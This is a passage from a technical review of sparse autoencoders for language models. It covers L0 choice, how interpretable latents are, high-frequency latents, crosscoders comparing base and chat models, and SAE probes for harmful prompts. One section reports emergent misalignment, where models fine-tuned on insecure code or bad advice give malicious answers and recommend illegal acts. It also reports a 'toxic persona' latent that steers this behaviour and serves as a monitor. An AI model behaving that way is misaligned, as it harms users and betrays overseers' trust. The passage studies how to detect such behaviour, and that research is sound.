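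People who use public SAEs can choose only from the L0 values that have been released. In Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, these are all below the values suggested by decoder similarity on Gemma 2 2B. If a latent has to catch every instance of a concept, the highest available L0 is a sensible default, and an L0 of 10, the lowest in Gemma Scope 2, is the riskiest choice.

For a new chat-model SAE, the comparison should use conversations. Kissane and colleagues found that a model's replies can activate many more latents than ordinary text, so an L0 chosen on web pages could be too low for those replies.

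## Whether the latents can be interpreted

To find out whether a person could name what a latent responds to, researchers have to read the text that activates it or have a language model read it. They can calculate reconstruction error, L0 and decoder similarity without reading that text. Apart from some work on frequency penalties, the studies in this section used base models, so they are only indirect evidence about chat models.

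### How people and language models rate latents

In a human study, each rater reads passages that activate a latent and judges whether they have one thing in common. Earlier studies mostly used the passages with the strongest activations, which makes a latent look more interpretable than it is because false positives tend to be weak. For example, a latent might activate strongly only on French text but also activate a tenth as strongly on unrelated text. Showing raters passages from the whole range of activations corrects this bias.

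Raters see only text where the latent is active, so they can notice false positives but not false negatives. For example, if feature absorption keeps a latent for words starting with S from activating on "short", raters would not see the error.

In automated ratings, a language model usually reads passages along with the latent's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of the latent. It then predicts the activation on each token using only the explanation and the text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

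An explanation can get a high score even if it is much too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "the word stop" scored well. Suppose "stop" appears 400 times in a text collection, 20 of them in those two phrases. The explanation then covers all 20 activations (100% recall), but only 20 of the 400 places it covers are correct (5% precision). If most of the scoring passages activate the latent, they contain few of the other 380 uses, so the score can stay high. The problem gets worse in wide SAEs, whose latents are more specific.

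### TopK, JumpReLU and Gated latents get similar ratings

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran both kinds of study on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B. The human study covered 81 SAEs. For each of the three designs, they studied three layers and three places within each layer (the residual stream and the outputs of the two sublayers). At each place, they used the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150.

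Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing the SAE's design, for a total of 405 ratings. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether each latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning it responds to one thing.

The answers were distributed similarly for all three designs. But each design received only 135 ratings, enough to detect only large differences. If half of one design's latents got a yes, another design's share would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only 45 of each design's ratings were for latents from the residual stream. The compared SAEs also had noticeably different L0s, as Bussmann and colleagues point out.

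For the automated study, Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explained 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and predicted their activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but scores varied much more within each design than between designs. As a baseline, Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights, which did markedly worse but still scored clearly above zero.

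The baseline shows that training makes latents easier to explain, but also that a positive score alone is weak evidence of interpretability. Part of the baseline's score may come from testing each explanation on the same passages used to write it, because an explanation can then score well by describing incidental details of those passages. This would raise the scores of all designs, so it matters less for comparing them.

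The results also combine SAEs with very different L0s, which could hide a difference that appears only at some L0s. Still, neither of the two methods showed a large gap, so interpretability ratings are not a good reason to choose between TopK and JumpReLU.

### Token patterns and the effect of L0

Gao and colleagues wanted a test that measures precision as well as recall, and using GPT-4 to predict activations on enough text would have been too expensive. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that explains a latent as a set of short token patterns. It works as follows:

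1. Take up to 16 random passages where the latent is active.
2. Cut each passage from the front to find the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each token in that ending with a padding token. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Add a padding token at the start to check whether the latent depends on absolute position.

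The resulting patterns are the explanation. Another 16 activations serve to measure recall.

On GPT-2 small, explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents, at the same width and a similar L0. Their precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. TopK usually sets to zero the weak activations that ReLU lets through and that no short pattern can cover. JumpReLU's threshold should have the same benefit, but the test did not include JumpReLU.

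The method cannot describe a latent for an abstract idea that can be phrased in many ways. A low score may therefore mean only that the latent responds to something other than nearby tokens.

Raising L0 made token-pattern explanations worse but improved two other measures, probing and the sparsity of a latent's effects. Probing tested whether any single latent could predict the label in each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment. A latent's effects are sparse if removing it changes the scores of only a few possible next tokens. Both measures got worse at an L0 of 512.

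A higher L0 also makes it harder to explain a prediction with a few latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated how much each active latent contributed to the score of the correct next token, by multiplying its activation by the slope of that score along its decoder column. They turned the sizes of these contributions into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and calculated

$$r = \frac{e^{S}}{L_0}, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

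Here $e^S$ is the effective number of contributing latents. If four latents are active with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is 2.56 and $r$ is 0.64. With equal shares, $r$ would be 1.

In every design, contributions were spread more evenly when more latents were active, and this effect was strongest for TopK. JumpReLU and Gated were nearly the same except in the residual stream at layer 31. An explanation that lists only the top few latents would therefore leave out more of the effect in a TopK SAE with a high L0. The paper warns against using this measure to judge the quality of the latents.

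### High-frequency latents

Random samples of latents contain very few high-frequency latents, which are those active on more than 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured frequencies over about 10 million tokens and found that fewer than 0.06% of latents were this frequent, even in the SAEs with the highest L0. At that rate, we would expect the 405 human ratings to include less than one such latent.

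These latents make up a larger share of the active latents on an average token than of the dictionary. An SAE with 131,072 latents at the 0.06% limit would have 79 of them, which would account for at least 8 active latents on an average token, or 24 if each were active on 30% of tokens. The SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100, so someone reading the active latents on a token would often see the same few. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that high-frequency JumpReLU latents tend to be less interpretable than others, although they become more interpretable in sparser SAEs.

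TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more of these high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs, and JumpReLU SAEs had no more than TopK SAEs. In the sparsest SAEs the number fell close to zero. The difference from Gated SAEs probably comes from their L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of an activation. Suppose this penalty and JumpReLU's L0 penalty both add 0.01 to the loss for an activation of strength 1. For an activation of strength 5, the L1 penalty adds 0.05 and the L0 penalty still adds 0.01. In a TopK SAE, an activation of either strength takes up one of the $k$ places. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs can therefore represent a strong signal that is present on most tokens without a larger penalty for its strength.

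At an L0 of about 70, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a small, separate group of latents that activated very often. Gated SAEs lacked this group but had extra latents active on 1% to 10% of tokens, so they may represent the same signals with latents that activate less often.

### Whether high-frequency latents carry real signals

The frequency penalty that McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2 can remove dense latents entirely. Whether removing them is an improvement depends on what they represent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of them represent something the language model uses. Rajamanoharan co-authored this paper and also worked on the frequency penalty.

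Their first test used TopK SAEs for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the high-frequency latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no high-frequency latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents instead, and the SAE trained on those activations learned high-frequency latents again. The results were the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

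This rules out the idea that training produces such latents whatever the activations contain, but it does not show that each latent matches one signal. A frequent latent could instead mix several sparse features that share a small subspace, and removing the subspace would remove that latent too. Sun and colleagues think some of the latents are such mixtures.

Many high-frequency latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the paper gives each latent $i$ the score

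$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $w$ is an encoder row and $d$ a decoder column. The score is close to 1 when some other latent has both nearly reversed. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the paper checked for these and found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

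The pairs exist because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose a signal varies between −3 and 3. One latent can represent only the positive values, so the SAE needs a second for the negative values. A rater who sees only one of the two will look for a topic or word that activates it, although the pair represents a signal present on nearly every token.

Sun and colleagues then sorted the high-frequency latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six kinds:

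| Kind | What the latents represent | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | In at least one pair, how uncertain the next-token prediction is | Last layers |
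| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Many layers |

The evidence is strongest for the pair that represents uncertainty. This pair lies mostly along directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. Before calculating those scores, the model divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its length. A component along one of these directions makes the vector longer and so increases the divisor, which shrinks all the scores and makes the prediction less confident. Removing the pair's information made the prediction more confident. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the divisor fixed, as expected if the pair acts through the divisor.

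Context-binding latents are harder to establish. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each latent in a pair, then had a second language model judge which latent's examples the generated text resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If these latents take their meaning from the context, no single description would fit them. However, the paper's evidence does not rule out that they represent something general that is hard to put into words.

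For position and word type, the evidence is only correlational, and the cut-offs are lenient. For example, a latent counts as a position latent if its rank correlation with position is above 0.4. The six kinds also cover fewer than half of the high-frequency latents. The paper's title is therefore too strong as a general claim, but there is good evidence that at least some of these latents are not artefacts.

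### What a frequency penalty might lose

An SAE trained with a frequency penalty could leave a frequent signal out of the reconstruction or split it among many rarer latents. If the signal were position in a sentence, the SAE might learn separate latents for nouns near the start, verbs near the start and so on. Each would be easy to name, but none would show that the model keeps a running measure of position.

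The paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs suggested that removing high-frequency latents might reduce reconstruction quality to that of Gated SAEs. But when Smith and colleagues penalized these latents in SAEs trained on a chat model, reconstruction became only slightly worse. The reconstruction therefore probably still contains most of the frequent signals. Gated SAEs have more moderately frequent latents, which also suggests that these signals are split among several latents. Neither result is conclusive, because a signal can matter to the model while accounting for little of the variance or next-token loss. One could test this directly by training linear probes for position and prediction uncertainty on reconstructions from SAEs with and without the penalty.

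A strong penalty may do more harm when the SAE is trained on chat-model activations. If half the tokens in a set of conversations belong to the assistant, a latent for "the assistant is speaking" would be active on about half of all tokens, and the penalty would push the SAE to split it up.

The penalty makes sense for browsing latents one at a time or searching for specific topics. For tracing how a model computes its output, an SAE without the penalty is safer, and opposite pairs are best read as one signed quantity. A third option is to represent frequent signals outside the SAE, as the bypass method that Delisle and Tan tested does for the first principal component.

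### Concepts that spread over several latents

A latent can have a clear description and still represent only part of a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values form a curve or surface, called a manifold, in activation space. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, years on a helix and temperatures along a line. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday shifted the model's predictions gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

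They say that an SAE captures a manifold if one small group $S$ of latents reconstructs every point on it. Leaving out the constant offset, this means

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

where $S$ has about as many latents as the manifold needs dimensions. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the manifold.

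Sparsity can favour tiling the circle of weekdays with seven latents, one for each day, because only one needs to be active at a time. Two pairs of opposite latents, one pair for each axis of the plane, could also represent the whole circle, but most days would need two active latents. The seven latents are also easier to name, but the "Wednesday" latent doesn't show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday.

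Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, on 500 million tokens. For each concept, they added latents to a group one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the group had more latents than the concept's manifold has dimensions. They call this dilution, meaning that many partly redundant latents share the concept and no small group covers it. Among the latents for calendar years, some were active on every tenth year and represented the last digit, while others represented the decade. A rater might well approve a latent for "years ending in 7" without learning that it is part of a larger structure.

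The study does not show whether TopK or JumpReLU does better. Its main result averages over designs. The target L0s were matched at 64, 128 and 256, but the study included only SAEs with explained variance above 85%. All the TopK SAEs that passed had 32,768 latents, while three of the four JumpReLU SAEs that passed had 65,536. The plots do suggest that different designs divide up the same concept differently.

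In a synthetic test with known manifolds, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best when $k$ was about 4. With a smaller $k$, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with a larger $k$, redundant latents became active. Like the toy models in the previous section, this result suggests that L0 can be too high as well as too low, but such a small test is no guide to the best L0 for a language model.

Researchers can partly recover a concept by grouping latents according to when they are active. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. In a BatchTopK SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder columns did not work, because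 latents that cover different parts of one manifold can point in very different directions. They call their method a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

### Words with more than one meaning

The opposite fault is a latent that fails to distinguish two different things. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tests for this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". The test checks whether the latent most active on the word is the same in both sentences when the meanings match and different when they don't.

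On layer 4 of GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not necessarily give latents with clearer meanings. That is a fair warning, and SAEBench supports it, but the ranking itself is weak evidence against TopK and JumpReLU:

- The TopK SAEs used $k$ = 96, 192 and 384. The largest is half the number of dimensions in the residual stream, far above the usual range, and recall improved as $k$ fell.
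- The paper does not compare the designs at the same L0.
- A figure caption in the appendix gives a different ranking, with JumpReLU ahead of both others.
- By default, the SAEs were trained on sentences from the dataset used to build the test.

F1 is also a poor measure for this purpose. An SAE with the same top latent in every sentence would not distinguish between meanings, but it would score 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. A public SAE for Gemma 2 2B scored lower, at 0.60. A public SAE for GPT-2 small scored 0.73, with a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.60. These figures imply that its top latent was the same in about 63% of the pairs where the meanings differed.

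The SAE may still distinguish the meanings despite such a result, because the strongest latent could represent the word "space" itself while weaker ones represent astronomy or gaps. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may not concern the word's meaning and suggest comparing all the active latents instead. In some cases the top latents did separate the meanings. When "space" meant outer space, the top latent raised the scores of words such as "flight" and "gravity". When it meant the gap between teeth, the top latent raised the scores of "layout" and "occupied".

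### Whether another training run finds the same latents

A latent found by one SAE often does not reappear in another trained from a different random starting point, which is a reason to doubt that it corresponds to a real feature. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Bhalla and colleagues cite this result when they call individual features unstable.

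Whether a latent has a close match in another run depends partly on the SAE's design. In Delisle and Tan's tests on GPT-2 small, all of the most influential latents in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had one, but few of those in TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs did. In the TopK SAE, matches were more common across the whole dictionary than among the most influential latents. Ghosh and colleagues found that the amount of training data also matters.

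Frequent signals are a likely source of the disagreement. Suppose two signals are present on nearly every token, with strengths of 3 and 4 on one of them. Two latents that point along the signals have a total activation of 7 on that token. Rotating both latents by 45 degrees gives an equally good reconstruction with the same L0 of 2, but the total activation falls to 5.66. An L1 penalty depends on total activation, so different runs tend to reach the same solution, though it may not be the one that matches the signals. TopK and an L0 penalty don't favor either solution, so different runs can reach different ones. Sun and colleagues likewise warn that high-frequency latents may cover the right subspace without lining up with the signals in it.

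Manifolds can have a similar effect, because latents can divide the same curve in many equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues found that, across SAEs of different designs, decoder columns and activations on random text matched poorly, but activations on a single concept, such as days or colours, matched well. This comparison was between designs, not repeated runs, but it suggests that SAEs can agree on a concept's structure while dividing it differently among their latents.

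High interpretability ratings do not show that a latent is one of the model's own units. Training a second SAE with a different seed and looking for a matching latent is a useful check before relying on a single TopK or JumpReLU latent. If there is no match, a group of latents may still carry the same information, which can be tested by training a probe on all their activations.

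## Features found in chat models and how well they serve

A latent can be useful even if it does not exactly match one of the model's own features. Researchers have used latents to find out what chat training changed in a model, to explain a harmful behaviour and to detect dangerous requests. Comparisons of a base model with its chat version give the best evidence that the sparsity rule matters for chat models.

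### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It takes the activation vectors $h^{base}$ and $h^{chat}$ that the two models produce for the same token at the same layer, and encodes them together into one list of latents. Each latent has two decoder columns, one for each model:

$$\hat h^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat h^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

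The lengths of the two columns indicate how much each model uses the latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare them with the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

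$\Delta_j$ is 0.5 when both columns have the same length and 1 when the base column has length zero. Latents with $\Delta_j$ between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, those at 0.9 or above as chat-only, and those at 0.1 or below as base-only. Earlier work suggested that chat-only latents were concepts the model learned during chat training.

### How an L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

The original crosscoder uses ReLU with an L1 penalty that includes the lengths of both columns:

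$$\mu \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which this penalty can make a latent look chat-only even when the base model also represents its concept. One is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. With squared error and $\mu = 0.8$, the penalty shortens each contribution by 0.4. The chat contribution falls to 0.6 and the base contribution falls to 0, so $\Delta_j$ rises from 0.8 to 1.

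The other is latent decoupling, in which two latents represent one shared concept. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 1 in both models. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of $\mu(1 + 1) = 2\mu$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that activate together give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, $\mu + \mu = 2\mu$, so the L1 penalty doesn't favour the shared latent.

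BatchTopK should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize column length, so nothing pushes a useful base column towards zero. A decoupled pair also uses two of the batch's available places, while a shared latent uses one.

To check for these faults, Minder and colleagues test whether a latent's chat column also helps to explain the base model's activations. They find the multiplier $\beta$ that gives the best fit:

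$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - h^{base}(x_i) \right\rVert_2^2$$

They calculate $\beta_j^{chat}$ in the same way and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent it equally. Fitting the reconstruction errors instead of the activations reveals shrinkage, because the error contains the missing base contribution. Fitting the reconstructions reveals decoupling, because other latents have supplied that contribution.

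### What BatchTopK changed

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and the training data were 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of conversations.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
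| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Latents with both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

The L1 crosscoder found 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but two thirds of them were false. The last two rows compare its 3,176 chat-only latents with the BatchTopK latents that had the highest $\Delta_j$. Far more of the BatchTopK latents passed the stricter tests. The printed BatchTopK count at a looser cut-off of 0.8 is 3,269, which is more than the 3,176 latents supposedly compared. The BatchTopK figures may therefore cover a larger set, though that is unlikely to explain a gap of 301 to 13.

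The figure of 134 probably undercounts the latents specific to the chat model. At least 167 of the 301 latents that passed the strictest test fall outside the chat-only group. BatchTopK also favours shared latents, because it ranks each latent by its combined contribution to both models. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget, they got more chat-only latents, but the number that passed the tests did not increase.

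The pattern was similar for two Llama models and their chat versions. In the L1 crosscoders, 50% and 58% of the chat-only latents were false, compared with 13% and 12% in the BatchTopK crosscoders. Minder and colleagues also report a false rate of zero for BatchTopK on models fine-tuned for medicine and for reasoning, but those two crosscoders found no latents specific to the fine-tuned model, so the zeros are not evidence of accuracy.

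This difference can be attributed mainly to the sparsity rule, because the models, layer, data, width and approximate L0 were the same. The columns' initial lengths differed, since each design needed its own value to train well. The experiment doesn't show whether BatchTopK is better than JumpReLU. JumpReLU's L0 penalty also ignores column length and is twice as large for two active latents as for one, so a JumpReLU crosscoder should avoid both faults.

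### Whether the chat-specific latents affect behaviour

Minder and colleagues then tested on 512 conversations whether these latents account for differences in behaviour. They added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. A lower KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own meant that those latents captured more of the difference.

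With BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of the reply, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, the half with the highest $\Delta_j$ did no better than the other half. But when Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by the fitted ratios, the top-ranked half almost matched BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat-specific latents, but column lengths were a poor way to identify them.

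With all their latents, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of replies and 59% over full replies. BatchTopK therefore made the relevant latents easier to find without capturing more of the change in behaviour. Over full replies, substituting the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than substituting its reconstruction, so both crosscoders missed a large part of what chat training changed.

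The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents include several that are easy to recognise:

| What activates the latent | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 27% |
| Stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | 32% |
| A refusal the model has just given | 97% |
| False statements by the user | 16% |
| Questions about the model's own experiences or feelings | 28% |
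| Questions that need information the model lacks | 39% |
| Requests to rewrite or paraphrase text | 59% |

Different latents activate for different reasons to refuse. The stereotype latent had an activation of 48 on a message expressing dislike of French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb. Steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder column to the activations, also produced different refusals. When the user asked how to make cheese, steering with the harmful-instructions latent made the model cite safety concerns, while steering with the stereotype latent made it object to generalisations about people. In both cases, the model still went on to discuss how to make cheese.

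About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens. Giving the model its real chat activations only on those tokens, and base activations elsewhere, worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. An SAE trained without template tokens could therefore miss much of what distinguishes a chat model.

A chat-specific latent may represent a new concept, or an existing concept that the chat model uses in new situations. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish the two cases. They studied only the middle layers of fairly small models.

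### Latents that track emergent misalignment

An ordinary SAE can also show what fine-tuning changed. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a TopK SAE to look for the cause.

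The SAE had 2.1 million latents and a $k$ of 64. Wang and colleagues trained it on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, using activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They expected the representations behind the effect to form during pretraining, so they applied this SAE unchanged to conversations with the chat model. Their search had three steps:

1. Run the chat model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculate how much each latent's average activation rises.
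2. Rank the latents by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original chat model with each candidate, and keep those that cause the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

Ten latents remained. The strongest, tenth in the ranking, is the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Six of the others relate to sarcasm or similar styles, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens characters the model learned in pretraining, which then affect its answers on other subjects.

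Steering is good evidence that the latents have a causal role. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is more convincing, because step 3 had already selected latents for having the first effect. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

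The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, which covered models fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code. The latent also gave early warning when Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data. It became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, some of which also gave answers graded as misaligned. Wang and colleagues think those answers came from general incoherence, but a monitor based on this latent would still have missed them.

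The study used only one SAE, so these results can't be credited to TopK. A JumpReLU SAE of the same size might have found the same directions. The result does show that a base-model SAE with only 64 active latents can explain an important change in a chat model. However, the fine-tuning was brief, and Wang and colleagues expect that longer training might require crosscoders.

TopK's influential latents often have no close match in another training run, as the previous section described. This matters less for steering than for claims about the model's basic units, because steering tests the direction itself, whether or not a second SAE would learn it.

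### SAE probes against ordinary linear probes

Detecting a known concept is a harder test for SAEs because there is a simple alternative, a linear probe trained directly on labelled activations. The linear probe uses every entry of the activation vector, while an SAE probe uses the activations of only a few latents. Researchers hoped these latents would represent the concept itself, so that the probe would rely less on accidental patterns in the training data and generalise better.

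Smith and colleagues tested this on a chat model, Gemma 2 9B IT, with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope at layer 20. They trained probes to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, using 4,046 prompts that included jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen.

Ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. SAE probes that used a single latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, they fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the new ones.

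Training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Gemma Scope's original chat SAEs had not been trained on real conversations, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs on chat data and trained others on it from scratch, with similar results. They also tried resetting some latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones left no room for chat-specific features, and adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. Neither change made a significant difference, so a lack of relevant training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

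Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. Linear probes trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Choosing latents better could not recover that information. A different activation function might preserve more of it, but these tests give no evidence either way.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. This broader test covered 113 classification tasks, such as detecting emotion in tweets or predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their main results come from JumpReLU SAEs on the base model Gemma 2 9B.

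For each task, the probe that did best on validation data was evaluated on separate test data. This shows whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps someone who must choose a probe without seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

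Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest L0 available at each of three SAE widths, because higher L0 gave better probes, and allowed up to 128 latents per probe. They separately tested an SAE with an L0 of 114 on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as text in another language. Ordinary logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probes there as well.

They repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs from Llama Scope and again got disappointing results, so the problem is not limited to JumpReLU. But the two sets of SAEs differ in language model, training data and L0, so comparing them cannot show which activation function gives better probes. They warn in a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that lower reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

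SAEs may also fail to learn many of the features that a probe needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test. The best SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* did much better, so such figures depend heavily on how the synthetic data are built.

### The case for discovery

These negative results are compatible with the persona study because the tasks are different. A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, while an SAE can list thousands of possible explanations before anyone knows which one matters. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority after their tests, but they still expect SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained failures.

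Smith and colleagues found from their SAE probes that harmful and harmless prompts in their training data differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the ordinary probes too, since those could have learned the same shortcuts.

In a stronger test of discovery, Wang and colleagues repeated the persona study's ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone who did not know what to look for could plausibly have found them by reading 100 descriptions, but testing what the latents cause would still require some idea of which behaviour to measure.

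There is less evidence that SAEs are better than simpler methods at discovery. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with the SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions, but they give no controlled comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find spurious patterns and poor labels, then got similar results without SAEs. In their post, they describe early gains repeatedly disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Discovery is still the more promising use, because a probe can't be trained without labels.

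### Applications of the 2026 releases

Developers have also started to use SAEs in training chat models. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, use one to choose a small set of examples for instruction tuning. Their SAE comes from Gemma Scope 2 and covers layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B IT, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 in the "medium" range of 30 to 60. The method gives each latent a score:

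$$\text{importance}_j = \frac{\mu_j\,\lVert d_j\rVert}{H_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the latent's average activation over the dataset, and $H_j$ is the entropy of its nonzero activations, which is higher when their strength varies more. The method then picks the 100 examples that most strongly activate the top latents. Swift and Psounis fine-tuned two other models on the chosen examples and compared the results with those of two existing selection methods, GRAPE and S2L:

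| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | Qwen 3 8B Base, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 0.31% | 12.16% |
| 100 at random | 0.00% | 12.00% |
| 100 chosen by GRAPE | 0.28% | 15.60% |
| 100 chosen by S2L | 0.55% | 14.77% |
| 100 chosen with the SAE | 0.95% | 13.66% |

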